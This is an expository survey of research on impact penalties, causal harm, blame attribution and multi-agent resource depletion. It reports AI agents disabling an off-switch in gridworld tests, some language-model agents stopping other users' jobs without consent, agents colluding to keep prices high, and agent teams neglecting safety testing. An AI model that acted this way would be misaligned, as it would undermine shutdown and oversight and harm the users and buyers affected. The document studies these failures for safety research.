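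Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For a robot, one might reward carrying crates and another climbing stairs. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get from the i-th function by taking action a and then pursuing that function as well as possible. This is its attainable utility. They divide the sum by Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing), so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter, then multiply it by a weight λ and subtract it from the task reward. Designers can generate the auxiliary functions at random. The idea is that breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the ones the designers left out.

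Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, whereas attainable utility penalizes any change in what the agent can achieve, up or down. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains as well because an agent that disables its off-switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

### What each baseline charges

The baseline can be the starting state, the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, or the state it would reach if the agent did nothing from this step on. Turner and colleagues introduced the third, called stepwise inaction. Suppose the robot runs on day 1 and walks for the next 29 days. The table shows the difference between the motors' strength and each baseline, in percentage points, before multiplying by β.

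| Baseline | Charge on day 1 | Charge on day 2 | Total over 30 days | Total if the robot only walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 5.95 | 6.89 | 552 | 423 |
| Agent never acted | 4.95 | 4.90 | 129 | 0 |
| Does nothing from this step on | 4.95 | 0 | 4.95 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for corrosion, even if it only walks. The robot can reduce this penalty by stopping the corrosion. Oiling its motors would be an acceptable way to do so, but the robot has just as much reason to lock the workshop door against people who let in damp air. Researchers call an agent clingy if it tries to prevent changes that it did not cause.

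The other two baselines include the corrosion, so the robot is penalized only for running. But comparing it with a world in which it never acted causes problems when it does something useful. Suppose its task is to apply a coating that permanently stops corrosion. The baseline motors keep corroding, so the gap grows to 26 points by day 30, and a penalty on any change applies every day. After collecting its reward, the robot could close the gap by running about one day in five, which would wear out the motors as fast as corrosion would have. In this example, a penalty on losses alone would prevent this behavior, called offsetting, because the coated motors have lost nothing.

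Under stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized for the coating once, on the day it applies it. From then on, the baseline also has coated motors, and any further run adds a penalty. In RoboToy, this penalty would have the same effect as reducing the reward to account for wear. If β is above about 40, the penalty exceeds the extra 2 in reward from a run, so even a tracking learner would walk.

Measuring delayed damage takes a further step. Suppose a run cracks a gear that breaks three days later. On the evening of the run, the gear still turns both in reality and in the baseline. By the time it breaks, the gear in the baseline is cracked too, so the robot is never penalized. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both branches into the future, with the agent doing nothing in each, and take a weighted average of the differences. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later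 time, which misses any damage that appears after it.

Other people's reactions are harder to handle. A robot penalized for everything people do in response to it has a reason to restrict them, but one that isn't penalized for their responses can avoid a penalty by persuading someone else to do the damage. Choosing a baseline doesn't determine which kinds of influence the robot should be held responsible for.

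### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid environments. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent should leave it alone. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls, and should not put it back. In a third, the agent has to move a box without pushing it into a corner. The following results are for relative reachability with discounting, scored 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one.

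| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Agent never acted | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Does nothing from this step on | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so the wrong baseline made a mostly harmless agent worse in both. For every penalty, the researchers chose the β that gave the best score on a measure hidden from the agent. The results therefore show that a good β exists, but not that a designer could find it without that measure.

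Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five tests, which involved pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | none |
| Attainable utility, starting state | off-switch, pallet |
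| Attainable utility, agent never acted | vase |
| Attainable utility, charging only for losses | off-switch |
| Attainable utility, learned without a model | off-switch |
| Relative reachability, agent never acted | off-switch, vase |

The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. The version that learned without a model failed because it compared actions only one step ahead. It had two steps to disable the switch, so it could do nothing on the first and still disable it on the second. Disabling the switch immediately therefore looked almost no better for staying on than waiting a step, and the penalty was 1 instead of about 250.

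*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The researchers used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On four tasks, the penalised agent did 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as much damage to existing patterns as an agent without the penalty. It earned more reward on two tasks, the same on one and less on one. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

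They also tried a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state. On two of the tasks where little changed by itself, this penalty protected the patterns better than attainable utility did, though the agent earned less reward. On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent usually earned no reward. A robot with corroding motors is in a similar situation, because its motors also change by themselves.

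More recent studies apply such penalties to language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents ask each other for favours, some of which would harm an absent team. A penalty for this harm reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers. It raises the penalty's weight after bad outcomes and lowers it after good ones.

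### Causal definitions of harm

Impact measures count changes to the world, while doctors and courts more often need to know whether an action harmed a particular person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = the expected value, given what happened, of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U is how well off the person is. The default action plays the role of the baseline.

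Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. In both cases 80% survive, so an agent that counted only survivors would rate the treatments equally. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it. They make up 10% of all patients, and the patients it saves who would have died make up 40%, so its harm is 0.1 and its benefit is 0.4. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments.

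Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the agent's objective, so that the agent prefers treatment 1. They applied this method to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. A dose lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that ignores what would have happened otherwise can lead to needlessly harmful choices after some change in the environment.

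Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. By their definition, an action harms somebody if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

One test for causation is to change the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him without the heart attack, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise shows no harm. But the cannonball did not actually kill him. If that fact is held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

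Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by ignoring selected chains of cause and effect, but Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the chains gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed can lead us to blame the wrong person. In their counterexample, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper shoots the soldier because the officer does nothing, and a second would have shot him if the officer had tried a rescue. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed him.

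The two groups also disagree about defaults. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the doctor's action may itself be the default, and the formula then gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this a flaw. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default for this question is no treatment. Neither group offers a general rule for choosing a default. The choice matters just as much in the motor example. If the owner expects the robot to run every day, running is the default and the formula gives zero harm for it.

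### Damage with two sufficient causes

Suppose two controllers, A and B, each send a surge to the same motor at the same moment. Either surge alone would burn out the motor, which costs 10 to replace. An impact measure that treats the other controller as part of the environment attributes none of this cost to A, because B's surge would have burned out the motor anyway, and none to B for the same reason.

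Counterfactual harm gives the same result for each controller alone. Ignoring selected chains of effects does not help, because neither surge prevented the other. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the two surges together are the cause, and each is only part of it. The pair harmed the owner, but the definition does not divide the harm between the controllers.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study how to make such divisions. They define a team's shortfall as the return of the best joint policy minus the return of the actual one. An agent's marginal contribution is how much the return would rise if it alone switched to its best policy. Its Shapley value is the average rise when it switches, taken over every order in which the agents could switch. Li and colleagues' method does the same with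 single actions. Here, the first controller to switch adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

| Method | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Beckers and colleagues | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause of harm |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 in total |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 10 in total |

The Shapley value divides the whole loss among the agents, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can raise an agent's blame after the agent adopts a policy that improves the team's return. Using it as a training signal could therefore discourage improvement. Marginal contribution never raises blame for such an improvement, but in this example it gives neither controller a reason to change. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another method that also never raises blame for such an improvement,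 but it leaves some of the loss unassigned. They also suggest that an investigator who is unsure how the agents behaved should never blame any of them more because of that uncertainty.

The answer changes if the two sufficient actions come one after the other. Suppose a robot with a weak gear runs on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the gear breaks on the first run. If the robot had walked on Monday, Tuesday's run would have broken the gear, so removing either run alone would not have saved it. But as in the Batman case, we can hold fixed that Tuesday's run did not break the gear, which makes Monday's run the cause. Stepwise inaction also penalizes Monday's run, because it compares the run with doing nothing from then on, including on Tuesday. It adds no second penalty on Tuesday, because the gear is already broken.

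### The need for a model

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody observes the baseline. To penalize the robot 4.95 points for a run, the designer must know that corrosion would have taken 1 point anyway. The records of a robot that has always run show only the total loss of 5.95 points. If the designer used a model that attributed the whole loss to corrosion, the robot would get no penalty for running, which repeats the tracking learner's mistake. Using the starting state as the baseline requires only a record of the first day, but it still relies on a prediction that nothing would have changed if the robot had not run.

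Turner and colleagues point out that penalising an agent after each mistake raises a credit assignment problem. Their method instead penalises the agent for any action that affects the auxiliary goals. The method works only if the agent has already learned how its actions affect those goals. For example, a robot that hasn't learned that running wears out its motors won't predict that a run will affect its ability to carry crates.

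Stepwise inaction is easier to model than the never-acted baseline. It starts from the actual state every day, so old errors do not build up, while the never-acted baseline moves further from anything the robot has seen. But both assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car would then go unpunished, because the crash would have spilled it too. In 2021, Kosoy proposed a possible replacement for agents that can hand decisions to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this baseline as the expected performance of an agent that always hands over.

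Designers can also work with a range of possible harm instead of an exact model. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, ordinary records are enough to estimate or bound the average harm of a system that advises experts. In the example of the two treatments, suppose a trial showed only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones survive. The treatment could then have killed between 0% and 20% of all patients, each of whom would have lived without it.

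For the robot that has always run, the damage from a run is between 0 and 5.95 points. A cautious designer could subtract the full 5.95 from the robot's reward for every run and nothing for walking. If corrosion caused the whole loss, the robot would lose some reward unnecessarily, but the designer could discover the mistake when the robot walked and correct the penalty. Estimating the effect from records that already contain both gaits, as OPEN does, would avoid this unnecessary penalty.

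Another approach is to reward an agent for remaining able to do tasks it may receive later, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes. The reward is designed to avoid making the agent interfere with changes it didn't cause. The paper leaves extending the method to environments with chance events for later work, and the agent still has to predict which tasks its actions would rule out.

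Testers can judge a software agent's changes by whether the user authorised them, without predicting what would have happened otherwise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 test tasks and counts any change the user did not authorise as collateral damage. By this standard, a tester could flag the sales agent's deletion of a database column at turn 3 without knowing that a report would fail at turn 50. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) examines similar cases, in which a coding agent completes its task but does unintended damage. Checking permissions would not detect wear on the robot's motors, because the owner allowed the robot to run.

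## A shared resource run down by many learners

A robot that perfectly predicts the damage it does can still have good reason to do it. Suppose ten robots share a rack of batteries, and each robot keeps its own rewards. As in RoboToy, running earns 10 and walking earns 8 while the equipment is new. Every run wears the batteries and lowers all ten robots' later returns by 1%. At γ = 0.9, a robot working alone should walk only if a run lowers its later returns by more than about 2.8%, so by that rule each of the ten should run.

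If all the robots otherwise walk, each one's later returns are worth 72 today. A robot that runs once gains 2 and loses 0.72. The other nine also lose 0.72 each, or 6.48 in all, but the runner's own return doesn't include that loss. The table gives one robot's total return.

| | It always runs | It always walks |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine always walk | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| The other nine always run | 53.7 | 45.0 |

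Running earns more in both rows. A robot has even less reason to walk when the others run, because they will wear out the batteries anyway. Each run would then have to cause a loss of 5.4%, rather than 2.8%, for walking to become worthwhile. When all ten run, returns are multiplied each day by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Each robot earns 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.904), or about 54, although it would earn 80 if they all walked.

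An owner who collected all ten robots' rewards would lose 9.6% a day by letting them run, so under the single-robot rule the owner would make them walk. Giving each robot the average of the ten rewards would also work, since a robot that ran would gain only 0.2 from the higher average and lose 0.72. The robots could also deter each other by all walking until one of them runs, and all running from then on. The first to run would then collect about 58 in total instead of 80, so none would have a reason to start.

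### How other learners blur attribution

That threat works only if the robots can detect when one of them runs. A single run lowers the next day's returns by 1%, which ordinary noise could hide.

When all ten robots run, each robot's returns fall by 9.6% a day. If one of them walked for a day instead, its returns would fall by 8.6%. Suppose each robot tosses a coin to decide whether to run or walk, and cannot see what the others do. The others' choices then make the daily loss vary by about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the 1 point the robot causes by running. Measuring that 1 point with a standard error of half a point would take about 36 days, and by then the batteries would support only about 16% of the original returns. With a log of every robot's runs, two days would be enough.

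The others may also be learning. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes what one agent faces in a game whose rules never change. From its point of view, the probability of the next state is

P(s′ | s, a) = the average of P(s′ | s, a, others' actions) over what the others are likely to do

This average shifts whenever the others update their policies. If the nine other robots switch from walking to running, the loss after a day of walking rises from zero to 8.6%, though the batteries wear exactly as before. Malenfant proves that, under certain conditions, a pattern of behaviour found in most successful runs will stay useful for a guaranteed number of episodes, which is inversely proportional to the others' learning rate.

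In the terms of Khetarpal and colleagues, the decline is entirely active for the ten robots together but mostly passive for each one, because about nine-tenths of it comes from the other robots' actions.

### Experiments with apples and fish

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put learning agents in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the game restarts. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents that learned independently collected plenty of apples at first, while they were still moving at random. After about 900 games, they had become so efficient that they stripped the orchard roughly halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when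 moving at random.

The harvest recovered after about 1,500 games because the agents learned to fight. Each could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. When only one of the twelve had the beam, it took over a territory, harvested sustainably there and collected more than the others. Because it had made part of the orchard private, it again faced the single-agent problem.

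In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models a similar problem, called GovSim. Five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everybody took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each agent gets 120 tons over a year. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

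Across the three versions, groups of GPT-4o agents made the resource last all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never made it last that long. Several emptied the lake in the first month, with each agent catching 20 tons. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer with purely selfish instructions joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

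The lake should be easier to preserve than the batteries. Suppose each of the other four agents takes a tenth of the fish in the lake every month. If the fifth takes one extra ton this month, the lake holds two tons less from then on, and the fifth agent's own tenth shrinks by 0.2 tons a month. At γ = 0.9, that loss is equivalent to 1.8 tons today, more than the ton gained, so even a selfish agent should hold back as long as the others do. If the others are about to empty the lake, holding back gains nothing. The fishery therefore has both a good and a bad stable outcome, while the robots have only the bad one unless they can respond to each other's runs.

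Some groups may have failed because they didn't foresee the joint effect of their catches. Piatti and colleagues improved survival with a "universalization" hint, which *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes as a line about what would happen to the resource if every agent took the same amount. The hint is both a forecast and a moral prompt, so its success doesn't show which one the agents lacked. *Theory of Scene* runs GovSim without the hint or any discussion.

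*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested ordinary Q-learners on the same lake. After a million training steps with γ = 0.9, five independent learners requested an average of 48 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. A likely reason is that every agent acted at random half the time during training. The others usually ran down the stock whatever one agent did, so an agent rarely gained by taking less.

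The paper's own algorithm, Kant-Q, updates an agent's estimates only when all the agents happen to choose the same action, so it learns what happens when everyone does the same thing. For the ten robots, it would compare 80 with 54 and choose walking. When the agents shared a random seed, and so explored in step, groups of five and of 200 both learned to take 10 tons each and caught the full 120. When they explored separately, their choices rarely matched, and five agents averaged only 50 tons. The method also doesn't protect against a robot that runs while the rest walk, because its agents neither detect nor punish a defector.

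When each agent's reward was the group's average catch, five agents that explored little preserved the fish stock and averaged 113 tons, but divided the fish unequally. With 200 agents and the same settings, the stock collapsed in the first month.

Asking what would happen if everybody did the same can also mislead. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to service A, which could complete six, or service B, which could complete two. All nine learned that A was working again. In one setup with a Haiku model, every agent chose A in all 24 trials, so three jobs failed each time while B went unused. Each agent had used the evidence, but the group could complete eight jobs only if some agents chose B.

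Newer models do better when all agents have equal powers. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), groups of four agents drew on a shared pool of money that doubled each round. Among equals, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. When one agent, the king, chose last and could take everything left, only GPT-4o still preserved it in every run. GPT-5 had also done so among equals, but with a king its pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Agents in this game also earn a share of whatever stays in the pool, which makes restraint more attractive than in GovSim. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), summarising other experiments, reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

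Restraint may not be enough if the resource is also shrinking for outside reasons. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) presents a fishery with hybrid change, in which the lake's capacity falls whatever the agents do. The five agents together need 35 units a round, but in the harshest version the sustainable catch drops to 28. They cannot all survive without savings from earlier rounds.

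### Feedback in a trust game

Learners can also run down a resource less tangible than fish. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), that resource is an environment in which investing is profitable. Each of 240 investors decides whether to hand one unit to one of 120 trustees, and all of them are Q-learners. A trustworthy trustee returns half of m, the factor by which the unit grows, and an untrustworthy one returns nothing.

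After 3,000 rounds with m fixed, the researchers copied the population. In one copy m stayed fixed, and in another it rose or fell with recent trust and investors' earnings. In runs where m started at 5.7, trust was already declining as the agents learned. Letting m change lowered the share of interactions with successful trust by a further 0.40 percentage points, averaged over the next 9,000 rounds. This effect is small. It grew in longer runs but almost vanished when the researchers measured conditions against a longer stretch of the population's past.

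When m started at 3.3, changing only the public signal about conditions while keeping payoffs fixed raised successful trust from 3.2% to 4.3%. This is partly because the learners store experience in tables. When the signal is new, they look up blank entries and choose at random, so they invest more often than they had learned to.

The researchers also exposed populations to the sequence of conditions that a different population had produced. Trust fell by 0.32 points, compared with 0.49 for the same populations under their own feedback. The difference was too uncertain to interpret, so the experiment does not show whether it matters that a population caused its own bad conditions.

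### One agent for each user

Many people now have their own AI agents, which work on shared calendars, codebases and budgets. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements, one agent for each user and a single coordinator for all users, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table shows results from three of the settings for Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other.

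| Setting and measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release queue: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

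In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

In the budget teams, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16 agents. Larger teams tended to score worse when they spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and the runs where they did so usually produced more value for the group.

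The remedies depended on the setting. When four or eight users shared a budget, adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value made the teams outperform the coordinator. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book the same day and act on information from any caller raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%. Among the assistants, the agent placing the order often hadn't yet received the relevant message. Blocking checkout until it had read its messages turned 73% of failed Opus 5 runs into successes, compared with 46% for simply trying again.

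Conflicting interests may explain the gap, but the coordinator also had all the information in one place, which could explain it too. In the clinic, better instructions helped without changing whom each agent served, which suggests that many agents had failed to act on what they knew.

### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

Agents with a common goal can fail in a similar way. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but meeting both targets was impossible with these patients. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

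With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. Tests of a model alone, or of its teams on one task, therefore poorly predicted how its teams would behave on another task.

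The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. They recorded whether any agent tested the complete sepsis program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The next table shows, in percentage points, how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, before and after adjusting for those three behaviours.

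| Arrangement | Improvement | Improvement after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after adjustment, which is consistent with the lead having helped by restoring testing and repair. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious. Group chat helped some models, but having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

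The adjustment alone cannot establish the cause, because the researchers did not assign those behaviours. A language model labelled them after being told how each program had performed, which may have influenced the labels. The comparison between teams with and without a safety lead is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the leads. For the recommender, the three behaviours explained the gap less well.

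Formal blame methods divide a loss after it has happened. Appointing a safety lead instead makes one agent responsible for looking for damage that can't be found by examining any single module. This wouldn't be enough for the ten robots, because each already knows what a run does. Their lead would also need authority to stop them or a share in all their rewards.

### The argument about solipsistic superintelligence

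Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, make a broader argument about systems trained as if nobody would respond to them. Developers train models on fixed text, refine them against frozen reward models and score them on fixed tests. After release, people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to the models. In the paper's opening example, rival booking systems make phantom reservations, restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stay empty even though the restaurants are officially full.

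They define endogenous non-stationarity as a change in transitions or rewards that deploying a policy π causes through other actors' adaptations:

P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a)

This resembles the policy-dependent process M(π) of Mandal and colleagues, but only adaptation by other actors counts as a cause, so worn motors would not qualify.

The main claim is that exploiting a regularity tends to destroy it, because heavier exploitation gives others more reason to adapt. Such situations usually have several stable outcomes, some much worse than others. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good ones. They argue that a system built to treat everyone else as part of the environment is unlikely to take part in that process, however capable it becomes.

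The paper's appendix defines a policy as self-undermining if the adjustment that most improves its training performance lowers its performance in deployment:

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

Its central proposition splits the change in deployed performance into two parts:

direct gain + the sum, over other actors, of (the effect of their change on the agent × the size of their change)

Suppose additional phantom bookings raise a booking system's payoff by 3, and restaurants respond with two extra units of overbooking, each of which lowers that payoff by 2. The net change is 3 − 4 = −1, so the bookings leave the system worse off. If restaurants added only one unit of overbooking, the system would still gain 1.

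The proposition is true when the system loses more from the others' reaction than it gains from exploitation, but that is almost the definition of backfiring. Its condition of "sufficiently aggressive exploitation" refers to the strength of the others' reaction, and the proof doesn't show that a more capable system provokes a stronger one. The formulas also require the reaction to be harmful, which the paper assumes in words. If assertive driving makes other drivers give way, for example, a stronger reaction helps the assertive car.

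The proposition concerns the agent's own performance, which an agent can improve without cooperating. A robot trained among nine robots that walk would learn to run and expect 91.7. If the other nine have also learned to run, it will get 53.7. They run because running gets them more than walking, not because this robot was deployed. Running also gets this robot more than the 45 it would get by walking. The robots therefore ruin their batteries even though none of them has a self-undermining policy.

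When a policy undermines itself, even a selfish agent has a reason to change it. Chen and Huang's method measures a policy's return in the environment that the policy produces. A booking system that likewise measured its returns after restaurants had responded would cut back its phantom bookings, even if its objective ignored diners. This is the best objection to the formal argument. Better optimisation can correct a policy that undermines itself, but the robots' problem remains even when every robot optimises perfectly.

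Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that a sufficiently capable system could predict how others will adapt. They reply that large deployments create unprecedented situations, that people react to predictions about themselves, and that responses can combine in too many ways to model. These replies are weaker against a system that measures responses instead of predicting them, although a trial could still push a market or an institution into a bad state that is hard to leave. They also argue that people must be able to contest decisions that affect them, even if the system's predictions are right. This is a substantial reason to want AI systems that take part in shared institutions, but it doesn't depend on the mathematics.

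Some of the evidence Trivedi and colleagues present complicates their paper's title. They cite research proving that Q-learners playing against copies of themselves can learn to collude in repeated social dilemmas, and experiments in which language-model agents kept prices high without being told to. They count such outcomes as failures for society because buyers pay for the collusion. But these systems learned to restrain themselves for mutual benefit, without training designed to make them cooperate.
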